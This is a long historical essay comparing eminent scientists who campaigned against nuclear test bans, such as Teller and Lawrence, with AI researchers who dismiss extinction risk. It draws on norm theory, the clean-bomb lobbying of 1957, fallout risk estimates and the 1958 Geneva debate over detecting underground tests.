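# Scientists who argue against restrictions: nuclear test bans and AI extinction risk

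## What is a counter-entrepreneur, and how does a norm take hold?

Scientists who help create a dangerous technology often lead the calls to limit it, while some of their most eminent colleagues campaign against the limits. This happened in the debate over nuclear test bans, which began in the 1950s, and it is happening again in the debate over whether advanced artificial intelligence could cause human extinction.

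On 1 March 1954 the United States set off a thermonuclear device at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The explosion was far more powerful than its designers had expected, and fallout, the radioactive material that settles after a nuclear explosion, landed on inhabited islands and on the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. A month later the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing. A test ban is an agreement to stop nuclear test explosions, either in some environments (a partial ban) or everywhere (a comprehensive ban). The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began formal talks in 1958, and in August 1963 they signed a partial ban that covered the atmosphere, outer space and the sea. Underground testing went on for decades, and the comprehensive treaty of 1996 has still not entered into force. Scientists argued on both sides. Opponents of a ban included Edward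 Teller, a physicist central to the American hydrogen bomb, and Ernest Lawrence, a Nobel laureate who founded Berkeley's Radiation Laboratory.

The AI dispute is about systems that could escape human control. Extinction risk means the possibility that advanced AI leads to the death of all humans. Researchers who take that possibility seriously want limits on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Some ask for outside testing or new laws, and others ask for pacing, which means slowing frontier development by agreement. Equally distinguished researchers think the danger is remote or imaginary and expect the limits to do harm. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for their work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio now warn of extinction, while LeCun dismisses the idea.

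### The life cycle of a norm

In both cases, the campaigners for limits seek a norm, a shared expectation about what behaviour is acceptable, whether or not anyone writes it into law. The best-known account of how norms arise is *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, by the political scientists Finnemore and Sikkink (1998). They define a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity. Because the standard concerns what is appropriate, breaking a norm brings disapproval, unlike dropping a habit. Nobody can observe a norm directly, so Finnemore and Sikkink look for the justifications that actors offer. For example, when the United States explained why it had to go on using land mines in South Korea, it showed that it recognised an emerging norm against them, since it would otherwise have had no need to explain.

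Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink divide the life of a norm into emergence, cascade and internalisation. During emergence, norm entrepreneurs, the people or groups that campaign for a new norm, try to persuade governments to adopt it. One was Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker whose experience at the battle of Solferino in 1859 led him to help found what became the Red Cross. He and his colleagues had to convince commanders to stop treating captured medical staff as spoils of war. Entrepreneurs need an organisation from which to work and a frame, a way of naming a problem that makes an accepted practice look wrong. Because other norms are already in place, they sometimes have to behave badly by the standards of the day, as the suffragettes did when they broke windows and refused to pay taxes.

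In a cascade, states adopt the norm quickly, many without any pressure at home. Governments that have already accepted it praise and shame the rest. Leaders accept it because they want legitimacy or the respect of other leaders. At the internalisation stage, people stop arguing about the norm. For example, few now debate whether women should vote or whether army medics deserve protection.

A norm reaches its tipping point, between emergence and cascade, when a critical mass of states has adopted it. After that, agreement spreads fast. Judging by the studies they reviewed, Finnemore and Sikkink say this generally doesn't happen before a third of all states have adopted the norm. Women's suffrage took more than eighty years, from the Seneca Falls convention of 1848 until 1930, to gain acceptance in twenty states, and then some forty-eight countries followed in twenty years. The ban on anti-personnel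 mines moved much faster. About sixty states supported it in May 1997, and by Finnemore and Sikkink's count 124 had signed the Ottawa treaty that December. It also matters which states adopt the norm. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state critical if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without that state. France and Britain produced land mines, so their support mattered more than that of a country that had none. The cascade went ahead even though the United States stayed out. Finnemore and Sikkink concede that no one has explained why tipping occurs or how to predict it, and many norms never reach that point.

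The one-third rule suits land mines better than nuclear explosions or frontier AI, because only a handful of states can test nuclear weapons or build frontier AI. A test ban signed only by non-nuclear states would have stopped no tests. The 1996 treaty therefore takes effect only after 44 listed states, all with nuclear reactors, have ratified it. When so few governments are critical, a dissenting scientist also needs to reach very few of them.

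The norm against using nuclear weapons in war has passed unevenly through the stages. In March 1955 President Eisenhower said publicly that he saw no reason not to use them on military targets much as one would use a bullet. No state has used one in war since August 1945. That record alone does not prove a norm, since fear of retaliation could also produce it, and Finnemore and Sikkink insist on separating a norm's existence from the behaviour it is meant to explain. Better evidence is that officials came to describe nuclear weapons as a last resort, needing a justification that no one demands for artillery. Pratt (2019), in *From Norms to Normative Configurations*, places Nina Tannenwald's 1999 study of this prohibition among the major early works on norms. Internalisation remains incomplete, because states with nuclear weapons still plan for their use and defend those plans as deterrence,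 the threat of retaliation that keeps an enemy from attacking.

A norm's content also affects whether it takes hold. Finnemore and Sikkink, citing Sikkink's work with Margaret Keck, report that norms spread well across cultures when they protect innocent people from bodily harm and when a short causal chain connects the act with the harm. Fallout fits this closely. A bomb explodes, ash comes down, and fishermen fall ill. Extinction through AI would be the gravest bodily harm possible, but the causal chain is long, researchers dispute most of its links, and there is no precedent. The causal chain is the obvious target for opponents of either norm.

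### Those who resist

Scholars of norms at first paid little attention to such opponents. Bloomfield (2015), in *Norm antipreneurs and theorising resistance to normative change*, argues that the field gave norm entrepreneurs a special status, which biased its choice of cases. He adds an opposing role, the "norm antipreneur", for actors who resist a new norm and defend the existing order. He argues that antipreneurs have considerable tactical and strategic advantages where that order is entrenched, and that other scholars have underrated these advantages.

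Such advantages could have several sources. An entrepreneur has to win over a critical mass of states, while a defender of the existing practice only has to keep one or two critical states undecided. People judge the new proposal by the standards they already hold, and those standards favour the defender. Procedure also helps the defender, since a single permanent member can veto a resolution of the UN Security Council and 34 of the 100 US senators can block a treaty. Delay does not hurt the defender, because the existing practice continues during the talks. That practice was nuclear testing in 1954, and in the AI dispute it is the freedom of companies to train ever more capable systems.

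These advantages do not guarantee success. In 1982 the whaling states lost the vote on a moratorium on commercial whaling. Bloomfield suggests, as a preliminary hypothesis, that their opponents had more diplomatic and economic power, since every pro-whaling country except Japan was fairly small. Powerful states can also fail to stop a norm. China, India, Russia and the United States all opposed the Ottawa treaty, but Bloomfield notes that they have since largely conformed to it, mainly by no longer selling mines.

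Bloomfield places two more roles between the entrepreneur and the antipreneur. A "competitor entrepreneur" promotes a rival norm, and a "creative resister" opposes a proposal while reworking parts of it. A physicist who responded to the demand for a comprehensive test ban by offering to limit only the explosions that produced the most fallout would come close to creative resistance. An AI researcher who responds to calls for restraint by campaigning for the free release of models looks more like a competitor entrepreneur. One person can play several of these roles over a career, and the roles change as the existing order changes. Once the whaling moratorium was in place, the whalers were the ones who wanted change. A scientist who opposed a test ban in 1957 was defending the existing order, while one who calls for new tests today, after the long pause that followed the Cold War, is attacking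 it.

The plainer term "counter-entrepreneur" means a person or group that campaigns against a proposed norm, however entrenched the existing order is. In the nuclear and AI disputes, the counter-entrepreneurs who attract the most notice are eminent scientists. They cannot veto the norm themselves, but they can tell the people who can that the case for it rests on bad science.

### When the experts split

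Officials listen to such scientists because they cannot judge the technical questions themselves. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the essay that opens a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, described how experts acquire influence in this situation. His central idea is the epistemic community, a network of professionals with recognised expertise whose members have four things in common:

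- values that give them a reason to act
- beliefs about what causes the problem and which policies would help
- standards for weighing evidence
- a policy aim, which they pursue because they think it will improve human welfare

Sharing a profession does not make people an epistemic community. Haas gives the example of economists, who as a whole form a profession, while the Keynesians among them may form an epistemic community. By this test, the nuclear physicists of the 1950s were not one epistemic community, because they shared the same training but wanted opposite policies.

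In Haas's account, a shock or crisis leaves leaders unsure of the facts and sometimes of their own interests, so they turn to specialists, who explain what causes what and rule out some of the options. In time, members of this epistemic community take posts in ministries and international bodies, and their view becomes routine. In one of his cases, the protection of the ozone layer, atmospheric scientists who worked for a corporation held to their scientific beliefs against the company's immediate economic needs. Haas distinguishes an epistemic community from an interest group by what each would do if new findings undermined its causal beliefs. The epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate, and the interest group would not. This test is hard to apply to living scientists, but it is fair to apply it to both sides of a dispute.

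The mechanism depends on experts agreeing at every step. Divided expert authority exists when scientists of comparable standing publicly contradict each other on a question of policy. Leaders who consult them for certainty come away less certain, and can choose the adviser whose conclusion suits them. Haas acknowledges that leaders sometimes seek advice only to justify a policy they already favour. Summarising earlier studies, he observed that when the evidence is ambiguous and the experts are "split into contending factions", politics has tended to decide the issue more than technical merit has. He did not make this a formal prediction, and he does not say how large a split has to be or whether one famous dissenter is enough. Later work has done little to fill this gap. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, found that the concept had hardly evolved since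 1992 and that most researchers had studied only groups of scientists and single cases, which makes it hard to compare united experts with divided ones.

Agreement among experts does not guarantee influence either. Haas cites governments that reacted differently to the same agreed evidence, and international commodity talks that collapsed after the new expert consensus was that cooperation would bring no joint gains. He ties influence to a group's ability to win and use bureaucratic power. If so, a minority with posts and access could outweigh a majority without them. This is directly relevant to scientists who run weapons laboratories or lead research at AI companies.

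Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, credits an American epistemic community with a key role in creating the international understanding and practice of arms control. No nuclear war had taken place, so leaders' expectations about one rested on the causal theories and abstract models these experts supplied. Prominent weapons scientists fought arms control in the same period, so a split among experts evidently does not always stop a norm from taking hold. Today's leaders are in a similar position on extinction risk, with models and arguments but no past event to check them against.

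### What the label leaves open

A scientist who campaigns against one norm may be campaigning for another. Wunderlich, in *Dedicated to the Good?*, argues that norm advocates aim to stabilise the existing order as often as they challenge it, and she counts reformers who work within current structures as entrepreneurs, as well as revolutionaries. Opponents of a test ban could say that they were upholding deterrence and the duty to keep it credible. Critics of AI limits often defend open research, the expectation that scientists publish and share their work, and to them the person who wants to restrict publication is the counter-entrepreneur.

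Pratt notes that American officials who defended "enhanced interrogation" denied that it was torture, rather than claiming that torture was acceptable. A scholar who records the episode as a breach of the norm against torture therefore takes a side in the dispute under study. Pratt concludes that scholars should stop treating norms as fixed units with life cycles and should look at the shifting practices underneath. The life cycle can still serve as a rough guide if we keep this warning in mind. Scientists who opposed a test ban denied that testing would poison bystanders, and AI researchers who dismiss extinction risk likewise deny that the harm will follow, rather than arguing that it would be acceptable. Anyone who calls either group enemies of a safety norm has already assumed that they are wrong about the harm.

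For that reason, "counter-entrepreneur" must be used only as the name of a role, not as a judgement about who is right. Finnemore and Sikkink similarly note that no norm is bad from the viewpoint of the entrepreneurs who promote it, and that slaveholders too thought slavery was appropriate. Entrepreneurs do not always succeed. Many of the people who campaigned for women's suffrage also organised a powerful temperance campaign, but it never reached a tipping point.

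## How did Teller, Lawrence and the weapons laboratories argue against a test ban?

Teller and Lawrence had already won one campaign against colleagues who wanted restraint. After the Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb in August 1949, Teller pressed for a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, which would get its energy from fusing light nuclei. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that ran the American nuclear programme, asked its General Advisory Committee, a panel of senior scientists under J. Robert Oppenheimer, for advice. In October 1949 the panel advised against the programme. Two of its members, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge not to build the weapon. They argued that nobody could break the pledge unnoticed, because a hydrogen bomb would have to be tested.

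Teller and Lawrence bypassed the panel and took their case to members of Congress and the military. Most of the AEC's commissioners also opposed the programme, but one commissioner, Gordon Dean, came to think it regrettable but imperative, as Hewlett and Holl describe in *A History of the United States Atomic Energy Commission*. With Dean's support, the programme's backers in Congress and the administration persuaded President Truman, who gave the weapon top priority on 31 January 1950.

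The result raised Teller's standing. The United States exploded a device of more than ten megatons in November 1952 (a megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT), and the Soviet Union tested a 1.6-megaton hydrogen bomb three years later. The State Department's *Memorandum of a Conference With the President* (1957) records that Eisenhower said in October 1957 that he had always felt delay on the hydrogen bomb could have been fatal. Oppenheimer had lost his security clearance by then, after Teller testified against him at a hearing in 1954. Many physicists never forgave Teller for testifying, but the government had also shut out the best-known scientific critic of the hydrogen bomb.

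### The meeting of 24 June 1957

In the spring of 1957 Harold Stassen, Eisenhower's disarmament adviser, was negotiating with the Soviet Union in London and favoured suspending tests for twelve months. Lewis Strauss, the AEC's chairman, attacked the idea at a meeting in Washington on 20 April. Hewlett and Holl report that he said the country would lose a year of testing just as it was about to develop a relatively clean thermonuclear weapon, one that produced little fallout. He also argued that a ban would cripple the AEC's laboratories, because their best people would drift away while Moscow could keep its own laboratories fully staffed by decree. Strauss had most of the scientists' case ready two months before they took it to the White House.

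The scientists reached Eisenhower through Congress. Lawrence, Teller and a younger physicist, Mark Mills, testified before the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the AEC. All three worked with Livermore, the California weapons laboratory that Lawrence and Teller had helped to found in 1952 as a rival to Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. Senator Henry Jackson, a committee member who already admired clean weapons, came back from Livermore saying that the scientists hoped to make them "almost like Ivory Soap, but not quite". Another member, Congressman Sterling Cole, told Strauss about the testimony and the planned visit to the President, according to the historian Gregg Herken's *Notes for Chapter Nineteen* of *Brotherhood of the Bomb*. Eisenhower later said that he had seen the three men because the Joint Committee asked him to.

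Strauss brought the scientists to see Eisenhower on the morning of 24 June, for about 40 minutes (45 according to Time). They told him that the United States already knew how to make a very large bomb with 95 per cent less fallout, as a Federation of American Scientists newsletter reported soon afterwards, and that further development would remove nearly all the rest. They argued that stopping the tests would end this work, and that in a war the United States would then have to use weapons that killed people far from any target. They also warned that the Soviet Union could test in secret, and described possible peaceful uses for clean explosions.

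Eisenhower was worried about world opinion, and he also wanted to know whether the Soviet Union should have the clean bomb too. At a press conference on 3 July, he said that he had raised this the moment the scientists described the weapon, and that they had told him they would want the Soviets to have it as soon as they had proved it (American Presidency Project, *The President's News Conference*, 1957). He did not mention that Teller, outside the Oval Office afterwards, had asked Andrew Goodpaster, the President's staff secretary, to tell him that sharing it would not be a good idea (*Brotherhood of the Bomb*).

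Right after the meeting, Teller and Lawrence told reporters about weapons that were 96 per cent "pure". On 26 June Eisenhower predicted "an absolutely clean bomb" within a few years, with no fallout to injure civilians or bystanders.

The official American terms did not change. John Foster Dulles, the Secretary of State, had also heard the scientists and remained sceptical, and he wrote to Eisenhower urging him not to reverse his position on a test ban. The New Zealand Press Association's *U.S. Policy on Arms Cuts* reported Dulles telling the press on 25 June that a suspension of tests still depended on an agreement to stop producing nuclear weapons. Eisenhower said on 3 July that he would still accept some scientific disadvantage in return for a properly inspected agreement. But he now had a new reason to go on testing. When campaigners asked for a halt because fallout harmed bystanders,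 he could reply that more tests would protect those bystanders.

### What "clean" meant

Fallout comes mainly from fission, which splits heavy nuclei such as uranium into radioactive fragments. One of these, strontium-90, settles in bone. Fusion leaves mostly helium and fast neutrons. In the hydrogen bombs of the 1950s, a fission bomb ignited fusion fuel in a second stage, which designers usually wrapped in natural uranium. The fast neutrons from fusion split the uranium, and this fission could supply half or more of the bomb's energy. To make a bomb clean, designers replaced the uranium with a material that does not split, such as lead.

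Replacing a bomb's uranium jacket with lead reduces its fallout but also its explosive power. A ten-megaton bomb that gets half its energy from the uranium jacket becomes a five-megaton bomb of about the same size. Some fallout remains because the primary still has to be a fission bomb.

Eisenhower at first misunderstood the 96 per cent figure. On 3 July he said that a new bomb produced only 4 per cent of the fallout of the original one. Two weeks later he had to call Strauss to have it explained, according to the notes of the White House's *Pre-press conference briefing* (1957), and learned that the scientists meant a share of the bomb's yield, so 4 per cent of its energy still came from fission. For a ten-megaton bomb that is 0.4 megatons of fission, more than twenty-five times the Hiroshima explosion. If Eisenhower's first version had been right, and the original bomb had drawn half its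 energy from fission, the new bomb would have produced half as much fission. Either way the reduction was large, but the bomb would still have harmed bystanders. At the same briefing Eisenhower's chief of staff, Sherman Adams, marvelled at how quickly the public had taken up the idea.

Engineers had known for some time that clean bombs were difficult to build. Herbert York, Livermore's first director, had calculated that one would weigh three to five times as much as a standard bomb. According to Brotherhood of the Bomb, Livermore's clean design weighed six tons and the Los Alamos version more than eight, and both were far too big for the missiles then on order. Reducing a bomb's total fallout also forced designers to use a primary with a larger fission yield. Even a bomb with no fission would release neutrons that make the surrounding earth, air and water radioactive. One proposal was to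 trap these neutrons in boron, but one Livermore designer said this put you back where you started, because the neutrons first had to be slowed down in a hydrogen-rich plastic, which produced radioactive carbon.

The armed forces were lukewarm about clean weapons. They disliked giving up yield, and some officers feared that clean weapons might become the only ones they could test or stockpile, according to Brotherhood of the Bomb's *Notes for Chapter Eighteen*. Livermore itself was also working on a dirtier weapon. In 1956 it had told the AEC that it was close to a small hydrogen bomb light enough for a missile. This design used enriched uranium around the fusion fuel and was expected to double the yield for a given weight, but with much more fallout. The work led towards the warhead for the submarine-launched Polaris missile, which mattered far more to American strategy than any clean bomb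 did.

One critic, the physicist Ralph Lapp, who wrote often about fallout, published "The 'Humanitarian' H-Bomb" in September 1956, after Strauss first praised the new designs in public. In 1958 a reporter asked Eisenhower about Senator Clinton Anderson's charge that the military was stockpiling dirtier bombs while the State Department wanted clean ones (American Presidency Project). Anderson also said that the AEC would hold some clean bomb tests if it believed its chairman's claims. Strauss came close to calling Anderson a liar on television.

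At a news conference on 26 March 1958 (American Presidency Project, *The President's News Conference*, 1958), Eisenhower announced that he would invite United Nations observers to the Pacific that summer to watch a large explosion with reduced fallout. The ten-ton device was to sit on a barge at Bikini. Livermore's scientists meant to surround it with lead and borated paraffin, which a bomb dropped in a war would not have had, so that its neutrons would not make the seawater radioactive. Eisenhower cancelled the demonstration in July. That month Willard Libby, an AEC commissioner, told his colleagues that the summer's tests had brought a remarkable breakthrough, and he wanted them to press the Pentagon again to order more clean weapons. The military took low-fission versions of a few large bombs, but most of the arsenal still relied on fission for much of its power.

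The humanitarian argument for clean bombs had a more serious problem than the engineering. Stopping the tests would end test fallout at once, whatever the design of the bombs. A clean bomb could save lives only in a nuclear war, and then only if the side that owned it chose to use it instead of a lighter and more powerful one. An American clean bomb would have protected Soviet civilians and people in neutral countries. Americans would have been protected only if the Soviet Union had the same design, which Teller did not want to give it. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, said that no clean weapon could do a dirty job and called the whole discussion stupid.

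### One dose, two answers

Early in 1958 Teller took his case to the public. In the January issue of *Foreign Affairs* he argued that the United States could not rely on threatening all-out war and should prepare to fight limited wars with small nuclear weapons. This was a military reason for testing and had little to do with sparing bystanders. He and Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation and a consultant to Livermore, then wrote "The Compelling Need for Nuclear Tests" for *Life* magazine of 10 February, and a book, *Our Nuclear Future*. On 20 February Teller debated Linus Pauling on San Francisco television. Pauling, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, had just taken a petition against testing to the United Nations.

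Teller and Latter said worldwide fallout was about as dangerous as being an ounce overweight. Pauling said it would kill thousands of people and damage the children of many more. The two statements are compatible, though listeners could easily think one side had its facts wrong.

Estimates from the time can be used to check this claim. In June 1956 the National Academy of Sciences estimated that, if testing continued at the rate of the previous five years, the average American would receive about 0.1 roentgen (the unit of radiation dose then in use) from fallout over thirty years, compared with about 4.3 from natural sources and about 3 from medical X-rays. In May 1957 the geneticist Edward Lewis estimated in the journal *Science*, mainly from data on atomic bomb survivors and patients treated with X-rays, that each roentgen gives a person roughly two chances in a million of developing leukaemia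 in each later year.

Multiplying 0.1 by two in a million gives a risk from fallout of one in five million per year, or one in 250,000 over twenty years. No sensible person would change their habits over a risk that small. But about 2.8 billion people were alive in 1957, and if all of them received this dose, there would be about 560 extra cases of leukaemia a year, or 11,000 over twenty years. Leukaemia was usually fatal then.

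| Source of radiation | Dose over thirty years (roentgens) | One person's added risk of leukaemia over the next twenty years | Expected cases among 2.8 billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallout, if testing continues | 0.1 | 1 in 250,000 | about 11,000 |
| Natural sources | 4.3 | about 1 in 5,800 | about 480,000 |

The result is rough. It depends on the assumptions that everyone received the American average dose and that bone marrow received as much as the reproductive organs, for which the Academy made its estimate. It also leaves out other cancers and inherited damage, which worried Pauling more. The Academy thought its dose estimate could be wrong by a factor of five in either direction, so the number of cases could be anywhere from about 2,000 to more than 50,000. The calculation's most important assumption is that harm stays proportional to dose, however small the dose.

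Teller attacked that last assumption. In the debate he allowed that small doses might do damage, but said that they might equally do none and could even be helpful. He and Latter also pointed out that leukaemia was no more common in Denver, where the altitude exposes people to more cosmic rays, than in cities at sea level. This is weak evidence, because the expected effect is small. If living in Denver adds 1.5 roentgens over thirty years, Lewis's figure implies about three extra cases a year per million people, against a normal rate of about sixty. Differences between cities in the age of their people or the skill of their doctors would hide such an increase. The 560 extra cases worldwide would be even harder to find among perhaps 170,000 ordinary ones. Teller was right that nobody could measure the effect, but people could still have died of it.

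Pauling's case also lacked direct evidence. He calculated his totals by assuming that harm was proportional to dose, and nobody could identify a single victim of worldwide fallout. The totals grew very large when he added up the effects of radioactive carbon over hundreds of generations. Radiation-protection bodies have since based their rules on the same assumption as a precaution, but there is still little direct evidence at doses this small.

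Even if Teller and Pauling had accepted the same estimate of deaths from fallout, they would have judged it differently. Teller compared fallout with risks that people run for their own reasons, such as eating too much, but people in India or Peru had not chosen to breathe fallout from American and Soviet tests and received no benefit they had asked for. However, natural radiation would kill over forty times as many people by the same arithmetic, and if testing made a war less likely, that could justify several thousand deaths. The judgment then depended on whether testing did make war less likely, and training in physics gave neither man special authority on that question.

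The worldwide average also hid the exposure of people close to the tests, such as the islanders and fishermen of 1954. Strauss kept playing down the danger from the Nevada tests in public, but at a private commission meeting in February 1955 he said that they "apparently always plaster" downwind towns such as St George in Utah, according to Brotherhood of the Bomb. The agency that ran the tests also ran much of the research on their effects. Libby, who spoke for it on fallout, told researchers in February 1957 that unless the public understood fallout the programme might have to stop, which could be "disastrous to the free world" (quoted in Hewlett and Holl).

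### Cheating, knowledge and peaceful explosions

Teller also argued that the United States would obey a ban while the Soviet Union kept testing in secret and pulled ahead. Whether instruments could detect a secret test became a long technical dispute. But his argument also depended on the assumption that secret tests would help the Soviet Union more than open testing by both sides would, and other scientists who distrusted Moscow disagreed with that.

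Rabi made the case for stopping tests to Eisenhower on 29 October 1957. He said that American scientists believed Soviet missile warheads had a defect, which the Soviets seemed certain to discover if they went on testing. More tests would give the United States better weapons, but the Soviet Union would catch up. According to the State Department's record, Rabi thought it a tragedy that the tests had not stopped before the latest Soviet series. Eisenhower recalled often saying that a country in the lead should agree to stop, to freeze its advantage. Strauss objected that the Soviets could always "steal our secrets". A ban might therefore not hold them back, though new American tests would also have given them more to steal. In April 1958 the President's Science Advisory Committee sided with Rabi. It judged that stopping would preserve, for a few years, a technical advantage that the United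 States would otherwise lose.

York, who had worked beside Teller, later said Teller reasoned that the United States had to test to catch up if it was behind and to keep its lead if it was ahead. Brotherhood of the Bomb quotes York's conclusion that for Teller there was no circumstance in which a ban could serve American interests. If York was right, no discovery about Soviet weapons or about which country was ahead could have changed Teller's mind.

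Demands for inspection could serve the same purpose. In 1955 Stassen asked Lawrence to lead a task force on how to inspect a disarmament agreement, and nine of its first twelve members came from Livermore. Its plan called for 20,000 to 30,000 inspectors, mostly Americans, with their own squadrons of aircraft, at a cost of $600 million to $700 million a year. Strauss endorsed the study because he was confident that the Soviets would refuse on-site inspection. Lawrence seems to have meant the plan seriously. He told Stassen that if the Russians would not accept it, increasing visits and exchanges might be worth more than a very limited inspection system.

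Teller's broadest argument was that it is a mistake to forbid people to find things out. He once told a meeting that he was "extremely unhappy about any agreement which starts with the word 'don't'", and Louis Ridenour, a former chief scientist of the Air Force, replied that God and Moses had found the wording convenient. Teller was partly right, because some facts about nuclear explosions can be learned only by setting them off, and in 1957 nobody could say which of them would matter. But his argument goes too far, because it would rule out any limit on any experiment, and it offers no way to weigh new knowledge against the drawbacks of getting it. In the spring of 1957, Eisenhower told Stassen that the United States might be the hardest country to convince on limiting tests, because its scientists were fascinated by the basic research that tests made possible.

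Later events count against the fear that the laboratories would lose their scientists if they could not test weapons. The United States stopped explosive testing in 1992, and Los Alamos and Livermore have since maintained the arsenal with other experiments and large computers. But they could draw on the results of about a thousand tests, many more than they had in 1957.

Opponents of a ban also had a positive argument, that nuclear explosions could have peaceful uses. Eisenhower told reporters in July 1957 that a clean bomb might dig tunnels or move mountains, and that he did not want to deny civilisation the use of it. Teller and Strauss had talked of blowing a gap in the mountains around Los Angeles to let out the smog. The AEC set up the Plowshare programme, centred on Livermore. A ban on all explosions would have ended it, so its supporters had a reason to want exceptions, and an exception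 for peaceful devices could also cover weapons tests. When the AEC brought Eisenhower its plans for Gnome, an underground experiment, he said that announcing it "almost serves notice to the world" that his government had given up on an overall ban within a year, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference with the President*. Gnome went off in New Mexico in December 1961 and leaked radioactive steam. The AEC had carried out 27 Plowshare explosions by 1973, but no industry took up the method.

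### What the laboratories stood to lose

Livermore depended on tests more than most research institutions depend on any one kind of experiment. It had started late, and its first designs performed badly. After a failure in the 1954 Pacific tests, it told the AEC that it had to reconsider its entire thermonuclear programme. The clean bomb, which Teller and Lawrence later described to Eisenhower, was its only large weapons project from then until 1956 and kept it working on large bombs. The Polaris warhead then took over that role. Sybil Francis, who studied the laboratory's early years, credited Teller with a "remarkable ability to find convergence between his own interests and those of potential sponsors".

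Mills died in a helicopter accident in the Pacific in April 1958, during preparations for that year's tests. Teller, who had just become Livermore's director, feared that Eisenhower would cancel the series before the laboratory could test the Polaris warhead. He asked Mills's widow to write to the President, urging him to complete the tests in her husband's memory. According to Brotherhood of the Bomb, she also gave a newspaper interview at Teller's request, but refused to appear on a popular television show, which she considered "undignified".

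The stake matters because officials had to rely on people whose laboratories depended on the answers to questions about the clean bomb and the needs of the arsenal. It does not make Teller's arguments false. He had wanted a hydrogen bomb for years before Livermore existed, and he probably believed everything he told Eisenhower about Soviet intentions.

Los Alamos had a similar stake, but its director, Norris Bradbury, doubted the value of many of the new designs. He called the clean bomb "a poorer weapon of war" and "a damn big thing", and warned that designers could make a bomb cleaner only by giving up yield. Strauss ignored the warning. In January 1958 Bradbury complained to the AEC that the military now told the laboratory what to build. If that went on, he wrote, Los Alamos would become like a car maker, boasting every year of fantastic improvements when "only the fenders have been changed".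 Bradbury was not campaigning for a ban, and Los Alamos went on testing, but his view that many of the new designs were trivial removed one of the main reasons to fear a halt.

Opinion shifted at Livermore as well. York left for a job in Washington in 1958, and Teller complained that York had changed his mind within two weeks about what the laboratory should be trying to do. York later became a prominent supporter of a test ban.

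Lawrence also became more open to a ban in the last months of his life. In the summer of 1958 Eisenhower sent him to Geneva as one of three American scientists in talks with Soviet experts on how to police a ban. Robert Bacher, another of the three, said that after a week or two they were in full agreement on all the essential points. Hans Bethe, who had worked for a ban inside the government, remembered that "Lawrence surprised us" with his willingness to accept one. Lawrence fell ill during the talks and died that August. Teller continued to oppose a ban for the rest of his life.

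## Could secret tests be detected, and why did that dispute last so long?

In January 1958 Strauss told the National Security Council that Teller and Lawrence thought it would take several score of inspection stations to detect secret tests in the Soviet Union. Stassen had proposed eight or twelve stations. Nobody could settle the question from experience, because only one nuclear explosion had so far been set off deep enough underground to contain all its debris.

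Explosions in the air are hard to hide because they release radioactive debris and send out sound and radio waves. The sound of an underwater explosion travels a long way through seawater. By the end of that summer, Western and Soviet experts agreed that instruments could detect both kinds of test. A deeply buried explosion releases no debris, so instruments can detect it only from the shaking of the ground.

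### Explosions and earthquakes

The shaking spreads as seismic waves. The fastest, the P-wave, is a pulse of pressure that travels through the deep Earth much as sound travels through air. Seismologists work out where the shaking began by comparing the times at which the P-wave reaches different stations. They give the size of the shaking as a magnitude, with each whole unit meaning ground motion ten times larger.

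Earthquakes produce P-waves too. About ten earthquakes a day worldwide make waves as large as those from a 1.7-kiloton explosion, according to *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996). A kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT. In 1958 the experts accepted only one way to tell earthquakes from explosions, which they called first motion. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, so the ground at every station should move up first. In an earthquake two blocks of rock slip past each other, which pushes the ground in some directions and pulls it in others, so the ground at some stations should move down first. One clear downward first movement was therefore enough to remove suspicion of a test.

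The ground is never still, and the P-wave from a small or distant event often grows out of this background noise too gradually for anyone to tell which way the ground first moved. This first motion is especially hard to read at stations between about 1,000 and 2,000 kilometres away, because a layer deep in the Earth's mantle spreads the waves out before they arrive. If no station has a readable first motion, a small earthquake looks the same as a small explosion.

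Earthquakes also become roughly ten times more common for each one-unit drop in magnitude. A small error in estimating what size of earthquake a given explosion resembles can therefore greatly change the yearly number of suspicious events.

### The Geneva experts

The one contained explosion was Rainier, a 1.7-kiloton test in Nevada on 19 September 1957. The AEC announced that no instrument more than 250 miles (about 400 kilometres) away had detected it. After scientists protested, it raised the distance to 3,700 kilometres, based on a record from Alaska. That record was poor evidence too, because, as Richards and Zavales point out, it shows numerous other signals of about the same size within 24 hours.

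A panel under Bethe reported in April 1958 that 24 stations in the Soviet Union, with mobile inspection teams, could detect underground explosions down to one or two kilotons. Teller objected that the panel had ignored deliberate evasion. He had written in *Foreign Affairs* that the bootlegger has a great advantage over the police.

The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958, with Lawrence on the American delegation until he fell ill. The Soviet scientists thought that 100 to 110 control posts, along with existing earthquake stations, would be enough. Western scientists replied that the existing stations could identify only 50 per cent of five-kiloton events and 5 per cent of one-kiloton events. They added that a government running its own stations could switch a few wires to make an upward movement look like a downward one. Two young American physicists, Harold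 Brown of Livermore and Richard Latter of RAND, calculated that it would take about 650 stations to identify 90 per cent of events down to one kiloton. Sir William Penney, the head of the British delegation, proposed 160 to 170 posts on land, each with about ten seismometers, and ten ships. He expected this network to identify 90 per cent of events of five kilotons or more.

Much of the gap between these totals came from how small an explosion each proposal was meant to detect, not from disagreement about seismology.

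Both sides accepted a network based on Penney's. The experts agreed that it would identify at least 90 per cent of five-kiloton disturbances, according to the CIA's *Policing Nuclear Test Ban*, and locate them within a radius of about five miles. They estimated that 20 to 100 earthquakes a year on the continents would still look like five-kiloton explosions. Inspectors would have to search 40 to 80 square miles for each such earthquake, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?*. The conference did not settle who would send the inspectors. The West wanted every unidentified suspicious event to lead to an inspection, while the Soviet Union wanted a control commission, in which every member would have a veto, to decide each case.

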